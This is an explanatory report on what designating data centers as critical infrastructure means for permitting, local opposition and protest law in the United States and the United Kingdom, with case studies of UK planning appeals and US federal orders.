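# Data centers as critical infrastructure: what the designation does to permits, protest and local opposition

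## What "critical infrastructure" means in law and how people contest a data center

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for facilities and networks they treat as vital to security, the economy or public health, such as power stations, waterworks, telephone networks and hospitals. Data centers, which house computers and the power and cooling equipment they need, are a newer case, and the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) has made their status a political issue. The largest new data centers train and run AI models. A campus may need 250 megawatts or more, and many prospective neighbors object. In a Pew Research Center survey of September 2026, about three in five Americans said they would not want a new data center in their community (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026, *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*).

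Designation is the legal or administrative act that puts a facility, or a type of facility, on a list of critical infrastructure. Different bodies have drawn up many such lists for different purposes. One is used to offer free security advice, for example, and another to lengthen jail terms. What designation means for a data center's opponents therefore depends largely on which list it is on. A federal cybersecurity planner may treat the data center as critical infrastructure while the town's zoning code and the state's criminal code treat it as an ordinary commercial building.

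### Four kinds of designation

The best-known designation in the United States is a federal policy label that dates to the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, which Congress passed as part of the USA PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks. The act's findings, in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, name telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transportation as networks on which business and government depend. Its definition is much wider. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), it covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

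A definition like that does little by itself to settle which assets count. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked the states to nominate assets for a national database, the count went from 160 in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the entries included petting zoos and water parks. Congress then required a separate, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the country or a region. By May 2021 that list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. Residents cannot look up whether a nearby data center is on it because the list is classified.

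Most of the everyday work is organized by sector instead. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, coordinates sixteen sectors, from dams and chemicals to food and financial services, which it lists in *Information Technology Sector*. Data centers have no sector of their own, and CISA's description of the information technology sector covers hardware, software and IT services without mentioning them. Mark Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that data centers fall partly under information technology and partly under communications.

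The subcommittee was weighing whether to give data centers their own sector, as the United Kingdom did in 2024. Three of the four witnesses leaned toward a separate sector, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*, while the fourth said data centers were already part of the sector discussions. In August the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for a broader AI sector covering models, chips and data centers. Johnson (2026) covered the proposal in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* and noted that there were still sixteen sectors.

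The federal label mostly brings help. Johnson lists incident response, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence, often free, and a stronger claim on federal agencies' limited resources. Companies join the partnerships voluntarily. The help has shrunk. Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that in March 2025 DHS ended the arrangements under which companies and agencies had held confidential talks since 2006, and that it proposed a new framework in July 2026. Montgomery cited a 40 percent vacancy rate in key areas at CISA.

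None of this gives a developer a building permit, overrides a zoning code or makes it a crime to stand at a data center's gate. The Congressional Research Service describes one heavier federal penalty tied to critical infrastructure, under which judges may impose longer sentences for certain computer crimes that disrupt vital systems. The label could matter more for protesters if the industry's lobbying succeeds. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported in November that lobbyists wanted a new critical infrastructure designation, and that AI industry groups had spent months pushing for AI companies and federal law enforcement to share more information about US citizens.

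A federal label can also gain legal force when states adopt it. In March 2020 CISA issued guidelines on critical infrastructure workers to help states decide who could keep working during the pandemic closures. The guidelines were advisory, but some states incorporated them by reference into their closure rules, which made them law there.

State critical infrastructure trespass laws punish entering or interfering with a listed facility more heavily than ordinary trespass, and the list is usually in the text of the statute. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, finds that state definitions of critical infrastructure vary somewhat but generally include utilities, communications, power plants, and water and sewage pipelines. It regards data centers as largely included because they provide information services. Officials do talk about data centers this way, but a criminal court has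 to apply the words of the particular statute. A statute that lists only refineries, pipelines and power plants does not cover a server hall, even if the federal government considers the servers vital. It may still cover part of the campus, since a large data center often has its own substation and some have a gas-fired plant. Listing a facility changes what prosecutors can charge a person with, but it doesn't help the developer at the planning stage.

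When a government gives a class of projects priority status for permits, it tells its agencies to review them faster, with shorter deadlines or fewer steps. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order of July 23, is the main federal example for data centers. A scheme like this need not use the words "critical infrastructure", which is one reason people confuse priority status with critical infrastructure designation.

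Priority status binds the government that grants it and any governments under its authority. A federal order can speed up a federal agency, but it cannot make a county rezone farmland. Liu and colleagues note that the vast majority of data center projects are on private land, where developers need state and local approval. States have more power over local decisions because towns and counties get their zoning powers from the state. A state can override those powers entirely for a favored type of project, which lawyers call pre-emption, and West Virginia did so for certain data centers in 2025.

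Security regulation, the last kind, puts duties on the operator. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring certain critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. The April 2024 draft would cover companies above a size threshold and others that meet sector-specific criteria, and each company would determine its own sector. In February 2026 DHS was still arranging meetings to hear comments on the draft. A reporting duty gives neighbors no new rights and exposes them to no new penalties, and any effect it has on them comes through secrecy.

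### Ways to contest a data center

People who oppose a data center have at least eight ways to contest it. The table lists each with the designation that could affect it.

| Route | What the opponent does | Designation that could touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning hearing | Asks a town or county board to refuse the land use | Priority status, where a state pre-empts local zoning |
| Permit comment and appeal | Objects to an air, water or power permit | Priority status, through shorter deadlines and fewer reviews |
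| Lawsuit | Asks a court to overturn an approval | Priority status, where the law also limits legal challenges |
| Records request | Asks a public body for its documents on the project | Federal label and security regulation, for security information only |
| Ballot measure | Votes on a ban or restriction, or on the officials responsible | Priority status, where state law overrides the result |
| Moratorium | Persuades a government to halt approvals for a time | Priority status, where a higher government forbids the halt |
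| Lawful protest | Marches, pickets, holds signs | State criminal lists with broad wording; the federal label, if it brings more monitoring |
| Civil disobedience | Breaks a law openly, for instance by blocking a gate | State criminal lists, through heavier charges |

Zoning, the body of local rules on what people may build where, is the usual battleground. A developer often needs the land rezoned, or needs a special use permit, which a zoning commission grants only after reviewing the particular project. Either request tends to mean a public hearing. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers events up to March 2025, found that small local groups rely mostly on letter-writing campaigns and public comments at such meetings. (Data Center Watch is a monitor run by 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm.)

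These methods can work. In Peculiar, Missouri, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar fought a $1.5 billion proposal, and in October 2024 the city removed data centers from its zoning ordinance. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments withdrew its rezoning application for a 250-megawatt campus in early 2026. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Data center hate is snowballing* that the company blamed changes to the zoning ordinance, though the withdrawal also followed protests, petitions and crowded public meetings. It is often hard to tell which of these stopped a project.

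Permits for air, water and power come from state or federal agencies, and not all the political pressure is for faster approval. Pennsylvania now requires the local government's consent before it will issue state permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's alert to developers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 47 data center bills and resolutions that states had adopted in their 2026 legislative sessions by the end of July. Sixteen of them imposed new regulations and nine cut back existing incentives. Some of the bills he tracked would empower or require local governments to use their zoning powers on data centers, instead of pre-empting those powers.

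Lawsuits are slower and cost more, but they can hold up a project even when the plaintiffs are losing. Opponents of the PW Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion pair of developments in Prince William County, Virginia, brought at least three. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, the plaintiffs appealed, and in March 2025 Data Center Watch still classed the project as delayed. Its lead researcher, Miquel Vila, told Rogelberg that more of these fights might move to the courts. The federal permitting law President Trump signed in December 2026 gives developers more protection against legal challenges, but many cases do not depend on federal law. A Sierra Club attorney fighting the gas plants planned for Meta's Louisiana data center told Liu and colleagues that the case relies heavily on state laws.

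The federal label directly affects only one way of contesting a data center, the records request, and the effect is narrow. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, security information that companies voluntarily give to DHS is exempt from public-records laws. The act does not cover the zoning application a developer files with a county, or the county's own emails about it. The secrecy that has angered residents comes mostly from the non-disclosure agreements that developers ask local officials to sign. These are contracts that a developer can propose without any designation. Several state bills in Bernard's count would ban or limit them, and Liu and colleagues report that Amazon has stopped circulating such agreements for some pending projects.

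Voters can remove officials who support a data center or vote on restrictions themselves. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, they recalled two port officials in June 2023 for backing a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data center. More recently, restrictions have gone directly on the ballot. McGuireWoods reports that 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban. Liu and colleagues count more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers that passed in the November 2026 midterm elections, including at least 17 total bans. Several places will hold special elections on similar measures in early 2027.

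A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on approving or building a type of project. Dozens of towns and counties had passed one before any state did. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order pausing new large data centers for one year, the first statewide moratorium. A governor can usually withdraw an executive order without asking the legislature. The day after Hochul signed the order, Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that moratorium bills had reached the governor's desk in only two states, New York and Maine, and that neither had become law. Maine's legislature passed its bill in April, but the governor vetoed it. By August, lawmakers in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, and more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions.

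Lawful protest reached a national scale on July 18, when opponents held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). HumansFirst, a group co-founded by former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer, coordinated them. Texas had the most, with 18. The crowds were often small, with about a dozen people each in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in California's Imperial County, where it was over 100 degrees Fahrenheit. No national head count was available. The protesters' demands differed, and Kremer and some other organizers opposed moratoriums like New York's and asked developers for transparency and accountability.

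### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. In those three months the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, in 49 states. For all of 2025, its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* reports at least $156 billion in blocked or delayed projects, counting only those whose value was public.

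In its first report, Data Center Watch classifies a project as blocked when the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition. It classifies a project as delayed when the original timeline has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. Its researchers work from local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. If a blocked project is revived, they reclassify it as delayed, but they count a similar proposal on a different site nearby as a new project.

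That last rule has a large effect on the first report's totals of $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. One project, the developer Tract's plan for Goodyear and Buckeye in Arizona, accounts for $14 billion of the blocked total, or more than three quarters. Tract withdrew the plan in May 2024 after residents pressed officials to refuse the rezoning. Three months later, with the mayor's support, the company announced a similar project in the Buckeye area.

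Data Center Watch itself warns against attributing delays to opposition alone, because grid connections, financing conditions and ordinary regulation also hold projects up. The McGuireWoods alert of August 2026 still used the 2025 report's total of $64 billion for projects blocked or delayed.

The newest figure suggests that the acceleration may not be steady. Data Center Watch counts at least 106 projects worth about $198 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Liu and colleagues. Subtracting the first quarter leaves roughly 31 projects and $68 billion for the second, less than half as many projects as in the first. Some of the drop may come from the counting method, because a project that ran into trouble in both quarters would appear only once in the half-year total. Still, the first quarter looks more like a peak than a new baseline, though figures for the second half could change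 that.

Of the six projects that the first report lists as blocked, four ended when the developer withdrew, one when a city changed its zoning and one after a recall election. None of these outcomes required opponents to break the law. Priority status combined with pre-emption is therefore the designation that could weaken opponents most as a group, because it can remove the hearing or the local vote. State criminal lists affect fewer people, but those people could face jail.

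### Trespass and the constitutional objections to trespass laws

Someone who blocks a construction gate is usually charged with trespass, which means entering land or a building without permission or staying after being told to leave. Simple trespass is usually a misdemeanor, a crime that carries at most about a year in jail and often ends in a fine. A felony carries a possible sentence of more than a year in prison, and a person convicted of one can lose a job, a professional license, or the right to vote or own a gun. Some critical infrastructure trespass laws turn the same act from a misdemeanor into a felony. Much of the litigation over pipeline protests grew out of that change.

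A defendant can argue that such a law is unconstitutional as applied to what he or she did. A facial challenge is a lawsuit claiming that the law is invalid as written. A successful facial challenge can strike the law down for everyone, but it is harder to win. Courts do not throw out a whole statute merely because they can imagine one unconstitutional use of it.

Challengers often raise two objections in these cases. The first is vagueness: a law is void if it is too unclear for people to know what it forbids, or if it leaves the police to decide as they go along. For example, a statute that punishes anyone who "interferes with" a data center has a vagueness problem if a careful reader cannot tell whether it covers a picket on a public road that delays a delivery truck for five minutes. The second is overbreadth, which means that a law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along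 with the conduct it may rightly forbid. A ban on gathering within a mile of a substation would very probably be overbroad, but a ban on climbing into one would not.

Both objections reflect a worry about a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful protest or speech because they fear punishment. This effect is hard to prove because it consists of things people decided not to do. Courts generally want more than a plaintiff's claim to be afraid, and look for a credible threat of prosecution. A trespass law can have a chilling effect without producing a single conviction, so a low number of prosecutions does not show that the law has had no effect.

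## The United Kingdom's 2024 designation of data centres

The United Kingdom is a good test of what designation does on its own, because its government explicitly named data centers and changed no other law about them at the time. On September 12, 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that data centers had joined energy and water as critical national infrastructure, the British counterpart of the American federal label. They were the first addition since space and defense in 2015. The designation covers the buildings and the cloud companies that use them, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

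In the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, Kyle promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access for operators to security agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and government coordination of the emergency services if something went wrong. A ministerial statement the same day, UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), placed data centers under communications, within arrangements that the Cabinet Office already ran for other sectors. Neither document contained a bill, a regulation, a new offense or a change to planning rules. A committee of MPs later wrote, on the page for its inquiry *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (UK Parliament), that the designation offered data centers "more legal protections",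 but it is hard to find any that took effect in 2024.

However, ministers were also thinking about construction. In the same announcement they welcomed a £3.75 billion data center proposed for Hertfordshire, whose developer had just applied to the local council for planning permission. They also told Parliament they would look at how to create the right conditions for more capacity.

### Ministers overruling councils

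Anyone who wants to build a data center in England normally applies to the local council for planning permission. If the council refuses, the developer can appeal, and a planning inspector usually decides. Ministers can also take over ("recover") an appeal. The inspector then holds a public inquiry and makes a recommendation, and a minister decides.

Ministers have decided at least six data center appeals this way since 2023.

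| Site | Size | Ministers' decision | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodlands Park, Iver (first scheme) | 163,000 square meters, 147 MW | Refused | October 30, 2023 |
| Court Lane, Iver | 65,000 square meters | Approved | December 6, 2024 |
| Abbots Langley, Hertfordshire | 84,000 square meters | Approved | May 12, 2025 |
| Woodlands Park, Iver (second scheme) | 72,000 square meters, 90 MW | Approved | July 9, 2025 |
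| Manor Farm, Slough | 107 MW | Approved | June 10, 2026 |
| Brick Lane, London | 5,200 square meters, about 3 MW | Approved | July 29, 2026 |

The one decision made before the designation went against the developer and the five made after it went in the developer's favour, which might suggest that the designation made the difference. Project size doesn't seem to explain much. The Brick Lane building is tiny by industry standards, and the developer's own evidence, quoted in SmarterArticles' *Fifteen Jobs on Brick Lane* (2026), was that it would support fifteen full-time jobs. Tower Hamlets Council had rejected the plans, as Eichler (2026) reported in *Ministers call in £500m Brick Lane data centre plan*.

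Ministers set out in their decision letters how much weight they gave each consideration, so the letters can be checked for the designation's influence. Those for Court Lane and the second Woodlands Park scheme do not mention it. In the Court Lane letter, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Appeal made by Affinius Capital LLC* (2024), ministers gave significant weight to the need for new data centers, and also to restoring a listed farmhouse, reusing an industrial estate and cutting truck traffic by about 98 percent. The letter also covers matters that arose after the inquiry closed, including a July 2024 government consultation that touched on data centers, but not the September designation.

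The ministry's *Appeal made by Greystoke Land and Altrad UK Limited* (2025), on Woodlands Park, records that all sides agreed the area around Slough, west of London, needed far more data center capacity, about 2,486 megawatts between 2024 and 2029 on a mid-range estimate. Matthew Pennycook, the housing and planning minister, gave that need significant weight under a national policy paragraph on supporting economic growth that applies to businesses of any kind. The inspector had also wanted to give weight to social benefits and to the lack of any local plan for data centers, but Pennycook gave these no separate weight because he had already counted them elsewhere.

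The designation may still have had an indirect influence. Ministers adopted much of the inspectors' reasoning on need, and an inspector who knew that the government regarded data centers as critical might have rated the need more highly. But a developer could not have cited these letters as proof that the designation itself carries any weight.

A change in Green Belt policy had a much more visible effect. The Green Belt is protected land around cities where national policy allows most building only in "very special circumstances". In December 2024 the government created a "grey belt" category for Green Belt land that contributes little to the purposes of the protection, and made it easier to build there. The Woodlands Park inspector recommended approval even though he found that the site was not grey belt. Pennycook found that it was, and so gave no weight to the harm to the Green Belt. The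 law firm Jones Day (2025), writing after the third approval in seven months, saw "an unmistakable interventionist trend" and pointed to the new Green Belt rules.

Woodlands Park is the closest case to a before-and-after comparison, since ministers refused a data center there in 2023 and approved one in 2025. The law firm CMS attributes the 2023 refusal to harm to the Green Belt and to the character of the area. By 2025 the government and the Green Belt policy had changed, the estimate of need had grown, and the developer had cut the floor area by more than half. Any of these could have changed the result without the designation.

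National planning policy now requires councils to give substantial weight to the national need for data centers, both when they write local policies and when they decide applications, as Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs. The critical national infrastructure label did not do this in the Iver letters. In planning decisions, "substantial" usually ranks above "significant". When a resident speaks against a data center at a council meeting, the council must still give the need that weight, and would have to even if data centers did not have the label.

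### The challenge over Iver

Opponents can challenge a minister's planning decision in the High Court within six weeks, but they have to show it was unlawful, which is harder than showing it was unwise. Foxglove, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology, and the charity Global Action Plan challenged the second Woodlands Park approval. Their case concerned environmental impact assessment, a formal study of a project's likely effects that the law requires for some large developments. The government had decided that Woodlands Park did not need one because other measures would limit the harm. It then granted permission without requiring the developer to carry out those measures.

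In January 2026, in a letter quoted by Computer Weekly, the government admitted "a serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the planning permission. The developer, Greystoke, continued to defend the project. Parke (2026) reported the court hearing in *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre*. The court then allowed the claim to proceed, according to the campaigners' solicitors, Leigh Day, in *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026).

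The dispute ended in April, when Greystoke accepted that it had to guarantee the environmental measures in a contract with the council. Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026) calls this a precedent for all data center developers. That is a generous reading, because one company's concession does not bind courts or other companies, though councils may well ask for similar contracts now. Foxglove's account mentions no order quashing the permission. Oliver Hayes of Global Action Plan said that the community would still have to live next to the data center.

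Designation as critical national infrastructure did not exempt Woodlands Park from environmental law, and the government did not try to defend the permission on that basis in the letter Computer Weekly quotes. Opponents won binding conditions but did not stop the project. Foxglove is now preparing a similar challenge at Houghton Regis in Bedfordshire, where Central Bedfordshire Council supports the developer and approved a large data center without a formal assessment, according to Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026).

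Many approvals never reach this stage. Ministers approved the Manor Farm data centre in Slough (*Recovered appeal*, UK government, 2026), and the six-week period for a challenge then ran out. On July 27 the owner, Tritax Big Box REIT, told investors that the project could go ahead (*Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre*).

### A route that skips the council

In each of these appeals the developer had gone to the council first, but developers of large projects can now go straight to ministers. The Planning Act 2008 set up a separate process for nationally significant infrastructure projects, such as big energy and transport schemes, and in October 2025 the government laid regulations to let data centers use it. A developer who chooses this process asks for a direction under section 35 of the Act from the Secretary of State, who can give one only if they consider the project nationally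 significant. The developer then applies for a development consent order, a single approval that can also cover related works such as access roads. Inspectors examine the application and report to the Secretary of State, who decides.

Presenting the regulations to a committee of MPs on November 12, 2025, Pennycook described data centers as essential infrastructure and cited the 2024 designation as recognition of how much damage their loss could do. His speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), is the clearest link between the designation and planning. He used the designation to justify the change, but the change did not legally depend on it. When he laid the regulations, Pennycook (2025) confirmed in *National Infrastructure Planning* that developers of large laboratories and gigafactories (very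 big battery plants) could already ask for the same treatment under existing rules, though the 2024 designation had nothing to do with either.

Lewis Cocking, a Conservative MP, asked in the committee whether local people would still have a say, and Pennycook answered that they would. The council can submit a report on the project's local impact, which the Secretary of State must take into account, and residents can make representations during the examination. But the councillors they elected no longer make the decision. In an appeal, ministers have to overrule a council that has usually explained its refusal in public, whereas this route in effect pre-empts the council's decision on individual projects at the developer's request.

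MPs from other parties supported the change but complained about gaps in it. Gareth Bacon, for the Conservatives, noted that the regulations contained no definition of a data center and no minimum size. He also objected that the government was using guidance to replace the legal duty to consult communities before applying. Pennycook argued that rigid consultation rules had produced perverse results and that the government still expected early and meaningful engagement.

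Ministers had also promised a national policy statement, which would set out what makes a data center nationally significant and how to judge applications. Pennycook expected a draft at about the time the regulations took effect. The government published one on October 28, 2026, and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). By then it had already begun moving projects to the new route through directions, which settle who will decide an application but not the outcome. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government published one on July 1, in *Data Centre Campus, New Barn Road, Dartford* (2026), and another on December 2 for a site near King's Lynn, in *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026).

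The Bedfordshire council that approved Houghton Regis has lost the final say over a much bigger proposal, a £9.5 billion data center at Stewartby, which ministers will decide instead (Hutchinson, 2026, *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council*).

Lawyers for developers expect the label to help on this route. Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK* argues that the critical infrastructure framing matters when a project meets opposition, because decision-makers have to weigh local concerns against clear statements of national need. The point about statements of need seems right, since the policy statement will carry legal weight in these decisions once it is final, but the 2024 label will add little to it beyond rhetoric.

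The government has meanwhile tried to soften local opposition. Its Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 asks developers to meet tests on environmental standards and investment in local skills. Clark and colleagues note that the covenant is voluntary. Some developers may still comply, because those that do get quicker access to the electricity grid, and waiting for that access often delays projects.

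### Duties under a regulator

Supporters of designation can answer that it also brings oversight, and the best evidence for this is the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill makes data centers above certain thresholds "essential services" under the 2018 network security regulations. Operators must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises them. *Data centres*, a UK government factsheet on the bill updated in March 2026, cites the 2024 designation in explaining why data centers need these rules. The law firm Gowling WLG writes that the bill "brings to life" the designation.

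The link is weaker than that, because Kyle's department announced its plan for a cyber security bill in the summer of 2024, before it designated data centers. The designation created no enforceable duty, and a year and a half later the factsheet still described the new rules in the future tense. Gowling WLG explains that even after the bill becomes law, the duties start only when the government makes further regulations and writes codes of practice. In November 2026, Clark and colleagues' account of data center resilience still had a heading for government "proposals for reform".

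A more basic problem for neighbors is that the regulator will not be looking at the risks that concern them. Ofcom's job under the bill is to make sure that data centers withstand attacks and keep running. This protects the hospitals and banks that keep records there, but it does nothing about noise, water use or the diesel generators that worried people in Iver. In February 2026, Foxglove and five other organizations wrote to the government asking for a full environmental assessment of every new data center, proof that none would raise the country's emissions or worsen local water shortages, and a way to assess the combined effect of all the projects. Designation provides none of this, and a regulator focused on keeping servers running might even favor more backup generators.

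### Protest and the list of "key national infrastructure"

The critical national infrastructure list carries no criminal penalties, but a similarly named list of "key national infrastructure" does. Section 7 of the *Public Order Act 2023* makes it an offense in England and Wales to interfere, intentionally or recklessly, with the use or operation of infrastructure on that second list. Interference includes stopping a facility from working for any of its purposes, or delaying it significantly. The maximum penalty is 12 months in prison, a fine or both. It is a defense to prove a reasonable excuse or that the act was part of a trade dispute.

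The offense does not require trespass, so a person can commit it while standing on a public road. In that respect it is broader than many of the American trespass laws.

Parliament wrote a closed list into the Act:

- road, rail, air and harbor transport
- downstream oil and gas, meaning roughly the stages between production and the customer
- onshore oil and gas exploration and production
- onshore electricity generation
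- newspaper printing

Data centers are not on the section 7 list, and neither is communications, the sector in which ministers placed them in 2024. Water and the emergency services are critical national infrastructure but are also missing from section 7. Newspaper printing has never been a critical national infrastructure sector, but section 7 includes it because Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, blockaded newspaper printing plants in 2020. The criminal list seems to be based on where disruptive protests have happened, while the critical national infrastructure list is based on what the country most needs.

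Ministers can extend the criminal list by regulations, without a new Act. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. The government first used this power to add life sciences, a sector that includes laboratories that test on animals. The Commons approved the regulations on January 14, 2026, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, and the Lords debated them on February 4. The minister told the Lords that recent protests had deliberately targeted the sector and threatened the country's ability to make vaccines and medicines, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate (2026). The change took effect on February 12.

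An entirely peaceful sit-in at a gate can delay deliveries, and a significant delay is enough for the offense. The protesters would then have to argue at trial that they had a reasonable excuse. Supporters of the extension say that it leaves peaceful protest alone, and Magee and Newbrook (2026) point out in *Life sciences designated key national infrastructure in England and Wales* that human rights law still protects it. That is true of a march or a picket that doesn't obstruct anyone.

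No minister appears to have proposed adding data centers. In November 2025, UK Parliament's *Public Order Act 2023 Work packageable things* listed only the life sciences regulations under the Act. When Home Office minister Sarah Jones described the amended offense in March 2026, life sciences was the addition she named (Parallel Parliament, *Public Order Offences*, 2026).

Blocking a data center's gate in England today is therefore not a section 7 offense merely because the government considers data centers critical. Prosecutors can bring other charges, such as aggravated trespass, which covers disrupting lawful activity while trespassing and carries up to three months in prison. Section 7 could still apply to part of a protest. Blocking a major road outside the site might count as interfering with road transport, and a gas plant on the campus might count as electricity generation, depending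 on how a court reads the Act's definitions. The question about gas plants may come up more often, because the October 2026 covenant allows "exceptionally strategic" data centers to run their own generators while they wait for a grid connection.

If British protests against data centers became as disruptive as those against animal testing, ministers could add the whole sector quickly. The life sciences regulations took effect about four weeks after the Commons approved them.

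## United States federal orders and the December 2026 permitting law

The British government designated data centers as critical infrastructure first and changed the planning rules later. The Trump administration has mostly skipped the designation. An executive order of July 2025 gave large AI data centers priority status with federal agencies as "Qualifying Projects", and in December 2026 Congress rewrote the federal permitting rules for all kinds of infrastructure. Neither measure depends on whether a data center counts as critical infrastructure. Both matter a good deal to people fighting a pipeline or a power line, but much less to people fighting a data center on private farmland.

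### The July 2025 order

The White House order of July 23, 2025, applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, such as training models or running them. It also applies to the things those data centers depend on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, substations, turbines and computer chips. A project of either kind becomes a Qualifying Project if it passes any one of four tests:

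- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it

Any data center large enough to be covered by the order automatically passes the second test, so the $500 million threshold matters mainly for supporting projects. A pipeline that feeds a data center can get its own priority status, and a cabinet secretary can grant that status to a pipeline that meets neither threshold.

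The status brings money and quicker federal approvals. Trump told the Commerce Department to offer Qualifying Projects loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. Most of the order's other clauses concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action, such as issuing a permit or leasing land, before taking it. An agency can skip the study for a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally has no significant effect. Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help Qualifying Projects, and told the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, to work with them on new ones. Agencies must also presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. When an exclusion applies, opponents usually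 lose the comment period as well as the study.

Several clauses deal with particular agencies. The federal permitting council can put Qualifying Projects on its public tracking system, FAST-41. Full coverage under that system already cut the time to file lawsuits from six years to two. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to loosen rules under the main pollution laws and find contaminated sites that developers could reuse. Wildlife agencies were to make one assessment of the common effects of data center construction on endangered species, to cover ten years of projects. The Army Corps of Engineers was to consider whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for building in wetlands and streams.

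The federal land clause could change the most for neighbors. Trump told the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites for data centers, and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. The next day the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Federal property is usually exempt from county zoning, so a project there may never come before a local board, although a private tenant can still need state environmental permits. A January 2025 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked, had also opened federal sites to AI data centers, with conditions on clean power and labor standards.

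On private land the status does much less. The 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, would have met the size test, but Natelli Investments dropped it over a county rezoning that involved no federal agency. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so developers cannot sue under it when an agency moves slowly, and residents cannot sue under it when an agency ignores its limits.

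### Data centers as "critical defense facilities"

Trump's order of May 23, 2025, on advanced nuclear reactors comes closer to a critical infrastructure designation. He told the Secretary of Energy to begin designating AI data centers as "critical defense facilities" if they are at Energy Department sites or operate in coordination with them. The power equipment serving those data centers would become "defense critical electric infrastructure". Both terms come from section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015 to protect the grid from attacks and solar storms.

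Under that section, the Secretary designates facilities that are critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing outside power. If the President declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary can order utilities to protect or restore power to those facilities. The section also bars federal, state and local bodies from releasing sensitive information that a federal agency holds about critical electric infrastructure, even under public-records laws. This could block a resident's request for the engineering details of a data center's substation. The section does not affect zoning or create a trespass offense.

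It is unclear whether the department has designated any data center this way. Trump ordered it to start a process, so it could comply without designating any sites.

### What the December 2026 law changed

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (BAAJA) on December 3 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee had negotiated it with Democrats Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, who wanted the law to produce more renewable energy (Portuondo, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, 2026). The Senate passed it 62–33 and the House 249–176.

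Data centers are a small part of the law. The text its sponsors proposed in November, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), has three sections that directly concern them, on protecting electricity customers, collecting data on big computing loads, and a community assistance program. According to the summary in LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power and gas, must write the customer protections. Liu and colleagues report that large data centers will have to pay for the infrastructure they need, and that local authorities will get technical help to assess proposed projects, though the details are still unclear. That help could be useful to small counties.

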